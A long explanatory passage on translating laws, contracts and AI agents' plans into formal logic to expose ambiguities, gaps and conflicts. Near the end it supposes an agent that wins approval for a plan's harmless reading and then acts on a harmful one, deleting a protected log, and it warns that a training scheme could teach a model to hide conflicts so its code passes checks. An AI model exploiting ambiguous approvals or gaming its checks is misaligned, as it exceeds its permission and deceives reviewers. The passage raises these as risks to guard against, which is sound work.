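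Under the fourth reply, the deliberately open prose protects Rosa. The reply is less helpful for the rebate formula, because the authoritative version would be the line without brackets. A court could use the Python code as evidence of what the drafters meant, but only if the drafters had checked where the programmer put the brackets.

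## Loan agreements and company sales as computable contracts

A *computable contract* has terms that a computer can execute or analyse, wholly or in part. Coding draft contracts is a promising way to look for ambiguity because the companies involved can fix an unclear sentence themselves, without asking a ministry or waiting for a parliament.

Most of the statutes described so far set out how to work out a result from a set of facts, such as a tax or a number of seats, whereas a contract covers a series of events between two parties, in which one pays, the other delivers and either may miss a deadline. The contract usually still applies after a party breaks a promise, because it also lists remedies, and a party may find it cheaper to break the promise and pay for the damage. According to Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts*, company sale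 agreements also exclude references to statutory law as far as possible, so a reader can find most of the rules in the document.

Like legislators, the parties to a contract sometimes choose a vague term on purpose. A buyer and a seller who can't agree on how hard the seller must try to keep key staff can settle on "reasonable efforts" and close the deal. If they want more certainty, they can define "reasonable" in the contract, which is one of the approaches in *Transforming Commercial Contracts through Computable Contracting* (2020).

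### A loan as a table of states and events

Flood and Goodenough (2015), in *Contract as Automaton*, argue that a well-written financial contract is a *finite automaton*, one of the simplest models of a computing machine. It has five parts:

- a finite set of states, exactly one of which holds at any time
- a finite list of events
- a transition function, which gives the next state for each combination of state and event
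- a start state
- a set of end states

In their example, a bank lends a company $1,000 in June 2014. The company must repay $550 on 1 June 2015 and $525 on 1 June 2016. If it misses a payment, the bank gives notice, and the company has two days to correct the default before the whole balance falls due. Unpaid taxes, insolvency and a bankruptcy filing start the same process.

If everything goes to plan, the loan takes seven events, from signing to the second payment. Most of the contract covers what happens if it doesn't. Flood and Goodenough wrote every acceptable sequence of events as a single expression of 109 symbols, 82 of which are for sequences in which the borrower defaults.

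This is the part of their table that deals with a missed first payment, in simplified wording:

| State | $550 arrives | Time runs out | Bank gives notice | Default cured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payment due | On track again | Payment missed | | |
| Payment missed | | | Borrower notified | |
| Borrower notified | On track again | Whole balance due | | |
| Whole balance due | | Crisis | | |

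The full table has 27 states and 20 events, and 444 of its 540 cells are empty. Flood and Goodenough take an empty cell to mean that the event changes nothing. This is often right, as when a borrower goes bankrupt after the parties have already cancelled the loan. But Flood and Goodenough also hope to test automatically whether contracts are complete, and under this convention every table passes such a test. Somebody still has to check, for each empty cell, whether the event should really have no effect.

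Some of the empty cells above are harmless. Once the whole balance is due, the bank doesn't have to give further notice, so a second notice should change nothing.

The cell for a $550 payment when the whole balance is due marks a gap in the contract. The borrower owes $1,075 at that point, and the contract doesn't settle whether the bank must accept a partial payment. New York law, which governs the loan, may settle the question.

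Two other problems are translation mistakes. Suppose the borrower pays $550 a day late, before the bank has given notice. Clause 5 lets the borrower cure a default by putting it right and telling the bank. In the table, however, the late payment has no effect, so the bank can still give notice, and two days later the whole $1,075 falls due.

The "Default cured" column is empty because no cell in the full table uses that event for a missed payment. In the table, paying the $550 after a notice is enough to return the loan to good standing, but under the contract, a borrower who pays without emailing the bank hasn't cured the default, and the whole balance falls due.

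A cell with two different results would be a conflict, and the loan comes close to having one. Under clause 10, failing to act on the specified day is a "binding failure", but clause 5 gives the borrower a second chance after notice. On their own, these clauses would mean that a late payment both cured the default and came too late to cure it. The drafters avoided this by starting the rule in clause 10 with "except as may otherwise be specifically provided herein", which gives clause 5 priority. The deterministic automaton used here allows only one result per cell, so anyone who left out those words would have to choose between the clauses.

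The rest of the table contains a more serious gap. If the bank hands over the $1,000 a day late, the automaton has already entered a state called "Default (lender)" and stays there. The borrower has the loan, but no repayment ever falls due. The contract also has a gap here, because clause 5 lists only the borrower's defaults and nothing specifies what happens if the bank defaults.

### An automaton's lack of memory

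An automaton keeps no record of the past except its current state. Flood and Goodenough consider this a useful discipline for drafters, but it also causes errors in their table. If the borrower fails to pay a tax, receives notice on 31 May 2015 and pays the tax on 2 June, the automaton returns to the state in which it waits for 1 June, which has already passed. The first repayment therefore never falls due, although the contract requires $550 on 1 June.

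The lack of memory also hides an ambiguity. If there are several defaults, "the first to occur shall take precedence for the purposes of specifying outcomes". Suppose the borrower misses the first payment, files for bankruptcy a few days later, and then gets a notice about the payment and pays in time. On one reading, the bankruptcy no longer counts, because the missed payment took precedence. On another, the bankruptcy was only set aside until the missed payment was resolved, so the bank may now give notice of it. The table follows the first reading, since it doesn't record a bankruptcy that happens after a missed payment. Flood and Goodenough assume that defaults never happen simultaneously, which they call a cosmetic simplification, but that assumption doesn't cover this case because the two defaults are days apart.

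They acknowledge that the automaton moves much of a contract's discretion into the definitions of its events. For example, it takes a yes-or-no input for whether the borrower's assets exceed its liabilities, although an accountant may need to make many judgments to answer. This event is also defined incorrectly. It is meant to put the borrower in default for breaking its promise of solvency, but it reads "Borrower's assets exceed its liabilities", so on a literal reading the borrower defaults by being solvent.

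### Asking a solver about the sale of a bakery

Khoja and colleagues, computer scientists and lawyers at the University of Konstanz, built ContractCheck, a tool for company sale agreements. Their main example is an invented contract in which Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000. Payment and transfer are due at closing, 28 days after signing. Eva guarantees that the bakery can make at least 10,000 pretzels a day. If it can't, Chris has 14 days to complain, and Eva has 28 days to fix the problem. If she doesn't fix it, she must pay compensation within another 14 days. The last clause transfers the bakery to a bank as security for a debt.

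A person enters each clause as a *block*, which combines a standard sentence with fields for the parties, amounts and dates. ContractCheck turns the blocks into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, a solver that looks for values that make all the formulas true. Each claim has a date *d* on which somebody performs it, with −1 standing for "never". Eva's duty to transfer the bakery becomes

*d* = −1 ∨ (*d* ≥ 28 ∧ owner(bakery) = Eva)

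To check whether Eva can perform this duty, ContractCheck adds the condition *d* ≥ 0 and the fact from the last clause, owner(bakery) = Bank. The bakery can't have two owners, so no value of *d* satisfies all the formulas. The solver returns the conflicting formulas, and the tool shows the user the two clauses side by side.

ContractCheck puts several questions of this kind to the solver:

| Question | Result for the bakery |
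|---|---|
| Can each party perform each claim? | Chris can pay, but Eva can't transfer the bakery |
| Can the parties carry out the contract as a whole? | Yes: Chris pays on day 28, gets nothing and withdraws on day 29 |
| Can a claim fall due after it has expired? | Yes: compensation can fall due on day 71, but claims expire on day 70 |
| Does the transfer fall due before the payment it depends on? | No, both fall due on day 28 |

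For the second question, the solver looks for a way to complete the contract with as few broken promises as possible. If both sides could have kept all their promises, the solver would have found a way for them to do so. A contract can therefore be logically consistent as a whole and still be useless to the buyer.

Another check can expose a missing remedy by testing whether the contract can still be completed if somebody breaks a particular promise. If Chris had no right to withdraw, the solver would find no way to complete the contract without the transfer, and the drafter would know to add a consequence for breaking that promise.

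The researchers also tried ContractCheck on a more realistic agreement, 21 pages of German and English text adapted from a German form book, and planted five faults in it. In one, compensation was payable only from €20,000, while another clause capped all compensation at 1 percent of the €1.8 million price, or €18,000. The tool found all five faults, and the solver took at most 30 milliseconds per check. As with the faults planted in the French housing-benefit program, these were errors of the kinds the tool looks for, so the test doesn't show how many defects it would find in an unaltered contract.

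### What the solver couldn't find

Eva's promise to sell a bakery that belongs to the bank is a true inconsistency, because the two clauses clash on any sensible reading. The problem with the deadlines depends on how one reads the contract. Its text says only that claims "expire after 42 business days", without a starting point. The researchers counted from closing. They also treated business days as ordinary days, which the table below does too. If Chris complains on day 29, Eva has until day 57 to fix the problem and until day 71 to pay compensation:

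| The 42 days start at | Claims expire on | Compensation on day 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | Day 42 | Too late |
| Closing | Day 70 | Too late |
| Chris's complaint | Day 71 | In time |

If the period starts with the complaint, the inconsistency disappears. This may even be the more natural reading, since the 42 days equal the 28 days for repairs plus the 14 for payment. The solver could not detect this ambiguity in the clause because it was given only the formula that starts the period at closing.

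A solver can also miss plain translation mistakes if the mistaken formulas don't contradict each other. The contract guarantees "at least" 10,000 pretzels a day, but the formula requires exactly 10,000, so under the formula a bakery that made 12,000 would break the guarantee.

The compensation has similar trouble. The contract sets it at €100 for every 100 pretzels not baked, while the block uses €1,000. If the bakery makes 9,000 pretzels, the text gives €1,000 and the block gives €10,000. The formula printed in the article also has a bracket in the wrong place:

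(10,000 − pretzels/100) × 1,000

For 9,000 pretzels, this comes to €9,910,000, which is rather a lot for a bakery that cost €40,000.

Khoja and colleagues acknowledge that their formulas may not match a contract's intended meaning but consider this "rather unlikely" because the lawyers on the team reviewed them carefully. The bakery example suggests that such a mismatch is more likely than they think, though they may have taken less care over an invented contract. A drafter who has already noticed two readings can have the solver compare them, as Lawsky did with the home-sale exclusion.

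### What each language makes a drafter state

In *Composing contracts*, Peyton Jones, Eber and Seward (2000) designed a small set of building blocks, called combinators, for describing and valuing financial contracts. Grimmelmann counts ten. One of them, `or`, lets a party choose between two obligations, and another, `anytime`, lets a party choose when to take on an obligation. The designers considered separating these two kinds of choice a breakthrough.

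The sentence "The bank delivers $1,000 or ten shares by 1 June" doesn't specify whether the bank or the customer chooses. With the combinators, whoever holds the contract makes the choice in `or`. To let the other side choose, the drafter has to use `give`, which swaps the parties' roles. The drafter also has to state whether "by 1 June" lets somebody pick the day. But the language has no way to express notices, second chances or unpaid debts, since its purpose is to value the payments. Flood and Goodenough similarly complain that financial models in general tend to leave out what happens when a deal goes wrong.

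Stipula covers more of that ground. Crafa, Laneve and Sartor (2021), in *Pacta sunt servanda*, designed it around four features of legal contracts: agreement, permissions, violations and obligations. Like the loan, a Stipula contract moves between states. *Formal Verification of Legal Contracts* (2025) explains that only certain parties can use each function, and only in certain states, so a drafter has to specify who may do what and when. Programmers can transfer an asset such as money but can't create, copy or destroy it, so they have to account for where it goes.

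To express an obligation, the drafter writes an event that checks at a set time whether the party has performed and imposes a penalty if not. *From Legal Contracts to Legal Calculi* (2022) describes this as the standard way to translate duties. Stipula counts each deadline from when the contract creates the event. Someone coding the bakery sale would therefore have to decide when the 42 days begin, and could do so without telling Eva and Chris. Stipula also shares a weakness with the loan table. If the drafter forgot to let a borrower pay late, the program would not accept the money, and nobody could tell from the code whether the drafter intended this.

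L4, the Singaporean language for laws and contracts, has a fixed form for duties. A drafter fills in who must act, what they must do, by when, what follows if they do it and what follows if they don't. This form would make the missing consequence of the bank's late payment easy to spot. L4 also lets a drafter state *assertions*, which Lim and colleagues describe as properties of the rules that the drafter can try to prove. For the loan, a useful assertion would be that a borrower who has made a payment never owes it again. The table violates this assertion when the borrower pays late but before the notice. But someone has to think of the property first, and a drafter who had thought of this one would probably have coded the late payment correctly.

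### Has coding changed the wording of a real contract?

There is little evidence that coding a contract has led anyone to reword it. Researchers have coded real insurance policies, but their accounts are about whether the code works. A team at Singapore Management University (SMU) encoded an AXA motor insurance policy in L4. SMU's *Stanford CodeX's Insurance Initiative Project* reports that this required no major changes to L4, and mentions no changes to the policy. Stanford University's health insurance policy, Cardinal Care, also exists as a logic program, which *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) uses to judge how well language models code policies. That paper doesn't report that anyone reworded the policy either.

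The closest case is a research exercise on a contract for internet access. In *Model Checking Contracts* (2007), Pace, Prisacariu and Schneider translated part of the contract into a formal language. They then tested it for certain properties with a model checker, a program that explores every state a system can reach. If the checker found a sequence of events that broke a property, they wrote a clause to rule it out and ran the check again. Schneider's course slides, *Specification and Analysis of e-Contracts* (2008), add a last step of rephrasing the original contract in some cases. Nothing in the slides suggests that a provider adopted the new wording.

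*Computable Contracts in the Financial Services Industry* (Chaudhri, 2022) describes coding parts of an agreement for automatic payments on a car loan. The agreement takes effect on the due date in the loan contract or on an "other due date agreed between you and the Institution". A program would need a place to look up that other date, and the terms don't specify one. This kind of defect ought to lead to a change in the wording. Chaudhri concludes that coding makes people write contracts more precisely, but he doesn't report that any lender revised the sentence.

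The same agreement has a second problem, which he doesn't mention. If a payment is due on the 29th, 30th or 31st and the month has no such day, the lender takes it on the last day of the month. If a due date falls on a Sunday or holiday, the lender takes the payment on the next business day. Both rules will apply in February 2027 to a customer who pays on the 31st, because the 28th is a Sunday. The lender could take the money that Sunday, as the rule on short months literally requires, or treat the Sunday as the new due date and wait until Monday 1 March.

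Chaudhri's code for the rule on short months couldn't have exposed this, because it leaves out Sundays. It covers only payments due on the 29th and moves them to the last day of any month that doesn't end on the 29th. The customer would therefore pay on the 31st in March, even though March has a 29th.

Some companies may have quietly corrected their contracts after coding them. A lender that found an ambiguity in thousands of signed agreements would have good reason to reword the next version without announcing the change.

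## When language models do the translating

A human coder who can't tell what a sentence means will sometimes stop and ask, as the French programmers did when they phoned the lawyers. A language model can translate the same sentence in seconds and return code that runs. Given the rule for passengers "over 65 and disabled or unemployed", it might return either of the two formulas, and nothing in the code would show that the rule could be read another way. Human coders also make such choices without recording them, but they work slowly enough that they sometimes get stuck.

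*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the people who would normally argue about its meaning. The paper also counts vagueness as ambiguity. In one of its examples, an Iowa school district had to comply with a law against library books that depict "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen the whole catalogue instead of reviewing each book.

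People routinely settle ambiguities too, but a model does so for far more questions, and users tend to treat its confident prose as the final answer. An official interpretation usually has an author, reasons and a route of appeal, which a model's choice lacks. This difference is smaller for law that already runs as software, since outsiders couldn't make sense of the choices in CRISTAL either. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one meaning to be useful. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how often the choice does harm.

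### One article of the GDPR

Article 6 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data, such as consent or a contract. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) describes an attempt to translate it into PROLEG, a language based on Prolog with added constructs for exceptions and the burden of proof. The researchers gave a customised ChatGPT-5 a single prompt with five stages:

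1. Find the relevant recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the regulation.
2. Find the other articles that bear on the provision.
3. Combine all this into one detailed rule.
4. Rewrite the rule in if-then form, with separate conclusions, conditions and exceptions.
5. Write a Prolog program, for later conversion into PROLEG.

Lawyers then compared the if-then rules with the regulation, PROLEG specialists checked the code, and a third team wrote test cases.

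The lawyers found that the model moved conditions between rules without a clear pattern. For consent, it put the organisation's duty to prove consent in the main rule but the right to withdraw consent in a sub-rule. It left out the requirement to ask for consent in clear language. It also sometimes added the condition "data is processed", which is redundant in a rule about lawful processing. Some of these changes are untidy rather than wrong, because a condition can have the same effect in a sub-rule as in the main rule.

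The paraphrases did more damage. Article 6 allows processing in preparation for a contract only at the request of the person concerned, but one generated sub-rule omitted that requirement. An insurer that investigated people who had never asked for a quote would satisfy the sub-rule. Article 7(4) treats a company's refusal to provide its service without consent to unnecessary data use as one factor in judging whether that consent is "freely given". The model replaced this judgment with a rule that such consent is never free.

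The model also narrowed "vital interest" to interests essential for life or physical integrity. The lawyers counted this as an error because they thought property could qualify. But recital 46 refers to an interest "essential for the life" of a person, and the prompt included an instruction to use the recitals. This looks more like a choice between two defensible readings than a mistake, and a human coder might have raised it with the lawyers.

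The study covers one article, one model and one prompt, and gives no error rate. Newer models may drop fewer conditions. The lawyers found these problems by comparing the rules with the regulation, not by running the program.

### What accuracy scores leave out

Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Legal Requirements Translation from Law*, measured how accurately a model translated laws from 13 American states on when companies must tell people about a data breach. The resulting Python code records which parts of a paragraph are duties, permissions, conditions, exceptions or references, and keeps the statute's own phrases as text, but it doesn't decide cases. Singhal and Breaux annotated the laws by hand and ran 21 tests on each sampled provision, and the model's output passed 89.4 percent of the tests. About 82 percent of what the model extracted was correct, and it found about 89 percent of what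 it should have.

In the Maryland example, a company may delay notice of a breach if the police determine that notice would impede an investigation, or to work out the scope of the breach. The code lists both reasons as conditions but doesn't show whether a company needs one or both. It keeps "as soon as reasonably practicable" as a piece of text. A translation like this can be accurate and still expose very little ambiguity, because the program never has to return a result for a particular company.

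Scoring against one reference answer also hides ambiguity. When a sentence has two readings, a model gets full marks if it happens to choose the annotator's reading and loses them if it chooses the other.

*Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) cites a 2025 test in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8 percent of its code was syntactically valid. Valid syntax does not show that a translation is correct, since both formulas for the fare rule would be valid. Checking a program's answers is a better test, but *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) warns that a translation can give the right verdict in a solver without being equivalent to the reference translation. For example, both fare formulas give free travel to a disabled 70-year-old.

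The October 2026 survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* reports strong results from leading models in translating sentences into logic, but calls checking the meaning of the translations "an open challenge". One difficulty is that a sentence may not have a single formal meaning to check against, as *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out.

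### Translating the same text several times

Disagreement between translations can serve as a warning, much as it does between human coders, and models make extra translations cheap. The method has four steps:

1. Get several translations, either from different models or from repeated runs of one model.
2. Align their vocabulary, so that the same fact has the same name in each.
3. For each pair of formulas *F* and *G*, ask a solver for facts that make (*F* ∧ ¬*G*) ∨ (¬*F* ∧ *G*) true, which means that one formula holds and the other doesn't.
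4. If no such facts exist, the formulas are equivalent. Otherwise the solver returns a distinguishing case, which somebody can put to the author of the text.

For the two fare formulas, the solver could return a passenger who is unemployed, not disabled and not over 65.

The second step can go wrong in two ways. If one translation uses `unemployed` and another uses `has_no_job`, the solver treats them as unrelated facts and reports differences that don't matter. But if the software merges `past_65th_birthday` with `at_least_66` because both seem to mean "over 65", it removes a real ambiguity before the solver runs.

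### Amazon's checks on written policies

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service that uses repeated translation to check a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. A language model first translates the policy into variables and logical rules, which the company's staff can review. When the chatbot answers a question, three models each translate the question and answer into a premise and a conclusion, using the policy's variables. A solver then compares the three translations.

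Each translated claim gets a confidence score equal to the share of translations that support it. If two of the three models translate an answer as "this visitor may not enter" and the third as "this visitor may enter", the scores are 2/3 and 1/3. By default, any score below 3/3 produces the output `TranslationAmbiguous`, along with two differing translations and a set of facts that fits only one of them.

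A mistake by one model would also produce this output. AWS's reference page for it, *AutomatedReasoningCheckTranslationAmbiguousFinding*, therefore overstates the case in describing the output as a sign that the input has "multiple valid logical interpretations". An and colleagues also found that the cause could lie in the translated policy, for instance when two of its variables overlapped in meaning. Somebody still has to look at the distinguishing case and judge whether the text supports both results.

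They tested the service on 563 questions with answers, three times each, using policies that nobody had reviewed:

| | One translation | Three, two must agree | Three, all must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers approved | 27 | 14 | 10 |
| Soundness | 98.4% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Correct answers approved | 28.0% | 16.9% | 14.9% |
| Share of approvals that were wrong | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.6% |

Soundness here is the share of all 1,689 decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that approved nothing would score 100 percent. When the service required three translations to agree, it approved only 179 answers, and about one in 18 of those approvals was wrong. An and colleagues accept the low approval rate because a rejected answer can go back to the chatbot for revision or to a member of staff.

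The three models translate only the question and answer. The service translates each part of the policy once, so an ambiguity in the policy may never produce a disagreement. The pricing policy of an invented park, an example from An and colleagues, shows how this can happen. Admission costs $50, or 75 percent of that in the low season. Seniors get 40 percent off but pay a $10 processing fee. Visitors can buy credits in lots of five at $0.60 each and use them as dollars for up to half the admission, though this limits the discount to 25 percent. The policy ends, "A federal tax of 10% applies to the final expense."

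A senior with $35.40 asks about a visit in the low season, and the chatbot answers that it isn't enough. The service finds a way in:

- The low-season fee is $37.50. With 25 percent off and the $10 fee added, it comes to $38.125.
- Fifteen credits cost $9 and cover $15 of this. The other $23.125 is cash, so the visitor spends $32.125.
- With 10 percent tax, the total is $35.34.

But "final expense" could mean the price of admission rather than what the visitor spends on cash and credits. The tax would then be $3.81 and the total $35.94, which is more than the visitor has. Paying without credits costs $35.75 on either reading, so the chatbot would be right. The translation of the question and answer has a confidence score of 1.0 because the models' translations of what the visitor had asked matched. The tax rule was translated into only one formula, so there was no other translation to compare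 it with.

People found ambiguities of this kind when they reviewed the translation of Ryanair's refund policy. The policy offers refunds for delays of at least five hours, but doesn't make clear whether a passenger who took the delayed flight qualifies. It also doesn't make clear what happens if a death occurs on the day of travel instead of before it. The review took several person-hours. On 62 tests, it eliminated the two wrong approvals and raised the share of correct answers approved from 25 to 45.5 percent.

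The solver did find a clash in the same policy. One sentence denies a refund to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later one grants one to passengers the airline refused to board. The model had translated both as rules without exceptions, so they contradicted each other for these passengers. This was a mistranslation, since the later sentence is plainly an exception to the first, and a Catala programmer would have marked it as one.

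### When all the translations agree

Three translations can easily agree on an ambiguous sentence, just as a few human coders can. Running a model fifty times takes little effort and gives a 92 percent chance of exposing a reading that the model produces only one time in 20. But no number of runs will expose a reading that it never produces. Using different models helps only if they interpret text differently, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues list "monoculture", in which models all resolve a term the same way, among the risks of ambiguity collapse.

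*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) describes another check, the round trip. A model translates a text into logic, then back into ordinary language, then into logic again. A solver tests whether the two logical versions are equivalent. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), 135 of 144 requirements passed on the first attempt, and the other nine passed after one round of repair.

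This check catches formulas that a model can't reproduce, but it is a poor test for ambiguity. Suppose the model chooses A ∧ (D ∨ U) for the fare rule. It may translate this back as "Passengers over 65 travel free if they are disabled or unemployed". That sentence can be read only one way, so the second formula matches the first and the rule passes. The ambiguity disappeared in the first translation, and the later steps don't use the original sentence.

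*FOL-Proof* (2026) takes a more promising approach. Its software derives a sentence's possible readings from a linguistic analysis, then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to at least one of them. This test would accept either fare formula, because both are legitimate. A drafter would find the list of readings more useful than the test result. If two readings weren't equivalent, a solver could find a passenger for whom they give different results, whichever one the model had chosen. But the method works only for sentences that the analysis supports, and it would probably not help with the Italian seat allocation, where each sentence is clear and only the order of the steps is missing.

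### Asking a model to list the ambiguities

It would be simpler to skip the formal language and ask a model to read the law and list what is unclear. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, did this with Llama 3.3 on the 20 laws that Greek members of parliament mentioned most often in 2025. The model had to put each problem into one of four categories, and it listed 312:

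| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vague terms | 45% | "appropriate measures" |
| Details left to ministers | 25% | A ministerial decision due within six months |
| Circular references | 18% | An article that applies another law "as modified" by the same new law |
| Contradictory clauses | 12% | An eight-hour limit on the working day that employer and worker can agree to extend |

None of these categories covers a sentence with two distinct meanings, so the fare rule would not have fit naturally in the list. The vague terms may be deliberate. The working-time example may be bad policy, but it isn't a conflict in the sense used so far. Even if an exception is so broad that it cancels the rule, a program would still run and give one result for each worker.

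A simple search for 59 patterns, such as "reasonable period", found 214 problems in the same laws. Its results overlapped with the model's by more than 70 percent on vague terms and ministerial decisions, so the model mainly added problems in the other two categories. Antonakaki and Ioannidis are less confident about those. They expect that the model mistook some delayed starting dates for contradictions and flagged stock phrases that lawyers find clear. Over three runs on five of the laws, the shares of the four categories barely changed, but a model can repeat the same mistakes. No legal expert had yet checked the model's list.

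A list made by reading also doesn't include cases where the possible readings differ, so a drafter can't easily tell which items matter. In the experiments by Dong and colleagues, judging cases also worked better than asking a model directly. It may be better to have a model propose several readings of each sentence, formalize them all, and let a solver look for cases where they differ.

People who look for loopholes start from the case instead. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Hacking the Law*, quotes researchers who used language models to find "a substantial number of vulnerabilities" in German law that, as far as they knew, no one had recorded before. They published only those they thought harmless enough. Shapiro (2026), in *Posting Through the Singularity*, also thinks machines can find loopholes before lawyers do. *Legal Zero-Days* (2025) treats undiscovered flaws in the law as a security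 risk because someone could use one to disrupt a government.

Even unambiguous rules can contain loopholes, such as those that let a truck driver legally drive all day in one-minute bursts. Still, a model told to find a way to avoid a tax may try readings that a neutral translator would pass over. The German researchers think courts stop most exploits through interpretation, so many of these loopholes might fail in practice.

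### Treating conflicts and empty results as warnings

Heydari and Leowald propose using the formal language to detect unclear law. A language model would translate statutes into a version of Catala extended with obligations, permissions, prohibitions and operations on dates. A separate program with no language model would then check the code. They would treat a conflict error as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and needs human judgment, and an empty result as a sign of a gap in the statute.

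They have not tested this. They say they haven't benchmarked the design against other legal AI systems, and they base their argument on successes in mathematics and on earlier studies of model-written legal code. They also acknowledge that the code may express the wrong rule, which they call the specification gap.

Both signals have the same limits as when people write the Catala code. A conflict may only mean that the model failed to mark an exception, and no conflict appears if the model silently picks one reading of an ambiguous sentence.

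The proposed training could make this worse. The checking program would reward code that passes its tests and send failed code back for another attempt, and one suggested test is that the code contains no conflicts. If the statute itself contains a conflict, the easiest way to pass is to rank one provision above the other. The model could therefore learn to hide the conflicts that the designers want to find. To prevent this, the tests would have to include statutes with known conflicts and reward the model for preserving them.

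One of Heydari and Leowald's examples shows how a misreading could pass their checks. They summarise German law on deadlines by writing that a period ends on "the day corresponding to the day preceding the trigger". Suppose an event on 10 March starts a one-month period. If the trigger is the event, the period ends on 9 April. If the trigger is the first day that counts, 11 March, the period ends on 10 April, as the German Civil Code requires. The checking program would confirm that the deadline never falls before the trigger, and that moving it to a working day never makes it earlier. Both readings satisfy these conditions, so only a worked example with the right date would expose the wrong one.

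## Formalizing an AI system's plan before it is carried out

An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and operate other software. Many agents write a plan in ordinary language and wait for someone to approve it. On a company's server, the plan might be, "Delete logs older than 30 days or larger than 1 GB that are not linked to an open ticket." A log is a file in which a program records what it does, and a ticket is a record of a problem that staff are working on. After approval, the agent turns the sentence into commands. Like a programmer coding a statute, it has to resolve any ambiguity in the sentence, and by then nobody is reviewing its choices.

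The proposal is to translate the plan before anyone approves it. Software would produce a formal version that specifies:

- the preconditions of each action, which must hold before the agent takes it
- the effects of each action
- the order of the actions
- the conditions under which the agent stops

Any point the text doesn't settle would go back to a person as a question, and the agent couldn't start without an answer. Suitable languages already exist, such as PDDL (the Planning Domain Definition Language), in which a programmer describes each action by its preconditions and effects. Software then looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

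Researchers have studied parts of this proposal more thoroughly than the whole. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing agents' plans. They found no system that could reliably turn ambiguous requirements into correct formal ones across open-ended tasks.

### What the reviewer approved

Suppose an engineer named Priya approves the log plan, believing it protects every log linked to an open ticket. The agent interprets the plan differently and deletes one of those logs. The plan's wording supports both readings, so her approval doesn't settle whether the agent exceeded its permission.

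Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because two people can approve the same sentence while expecting different deletions. In some systems, one model writes the plan, another checks it and a third carries it out, and each interprets the sentence separately. An untrustworthy agent could exploit this by getting approval for a sentence that has a harmless reading and then acting on a harmful reading. If the reviewers approve a formal version, software can compare each of the agent's commands with what they approved.

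Dantas and colleagues describe a tool, AgentProof, that checks, among other things, whether an agent's workflow includes the required human approvals. Of 18 workflows, 55 percent failed a rule of this kind. But a workflow could pass this check and still ask the person to approve a sentence with two meanings.

### Four log files

Let O stand for "the log is older than 30 days", L for "the log is larger than 1 GB" and T for "the log is linked to an open ticket". The sign ¬ means "not". The plan has a protective reading, under which linked logs always stay, and a permissive one, under which an open ticket saves only the large logs that aren't old:

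(O ∨ L) ∧ ¬T (protective)

O ∨ (L ∧ ¬T) (permissive)

Four logs show the difference:

| Log | Age | Size | Open ticket | Protective | Permissive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 days | 0.2 GB | yes | **keep** | **delete** |
| B | 10 days | 2 GB | yes | keep | keep |
| C | 40 days | 0.1 GB | no | delete | delete |
| D | 5 days | 3 GB | no | delete | delete |

The agent deletes logs C and D under both readings, and also deletes A under the permissive one. Because the readings differ only on A, the software should ask Priya, "This log is 45 days old and its ticket is still open. Should the agent delete it?" Asking about B, which also has an open ticket, wouldn't distinguish the readings because both keep it.

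The formulas have the same structure as those for the fare rule, so an agent that leaves out the brackets will usually get the permissive reading and delete A.

The plan also doesn't specify whether a log's age counts from its creation or its last change. Suppose a program created C 40 days ago and last wrote to it 12 days ago. C would be removed under the first reading and kept under the second. Comparing the two formulas would never expose this ambiguity, because both use O and neither defines it. It appears only when someone has to calculate O from the dates the server stores, and a model may simply pick one.

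The formal version also has to state when the agent checks each condition. If Priya approves the plan on Friday and the agent runs it on Monday, some logs will have passed 30 days over the weekend, and a colleague may have opened a ticket for one of them. If the plan also tells the agent to close inactive tickets, it has an order ambiguity like the one in the Italian electoral law, because closing A's ticket first would allow the agent to delete A under both readings.

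The agent can delete D immediately, because D would be deleted under either grouping and either date, and leave A and C until Priya replies. *Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) describes a general method for this kind of caution. A language model proposes several formulas for a sentence, and a solver arranges them from strict to lenient. The model then answers small questions about the difference between neighbouring formulas. This places the sentence between stricter formulas that imply it and more lenient ones that it implies. Acar and Goldweber call the cases in between the "ambiguity residue", and a clarifying question has to settle these. For the two groupings of the log plan, the residue is every log that is over 30 days old and has an open ticket.

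The method was tested on security rules for Amazon's cloud service. In 20 cases that experts judged, it always chose a safe formula, while choosing the most common translation gave an unsafe formula in five. When the same model judged each formula as a whole, without the ordering, the chosen formula was also unsafe in five cases, and the model rejected every formula in another six. The test measured whether the chosen formula was safe, so it didn't directly measure whether the method finds ambiguities.

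The cautious choice also depends on the task. Keeping A is safe if Priya can delete it later, but if a privacy law required the company to erase old logs, keeping A could break that law.

### Checking that a plan works

Most research that translates agents' plans into logic does so to check whether the plans are correct. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods*, Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 translate benchmark plans into state machines. Each fact about the world became a true-or-false variable, each action changed the variables only if its preconditions held, and a counter kept the actions in order. The language models also wrote a temporal logic formula stating that the plan eventually reaches its goal, and a model checker tested whether it did.

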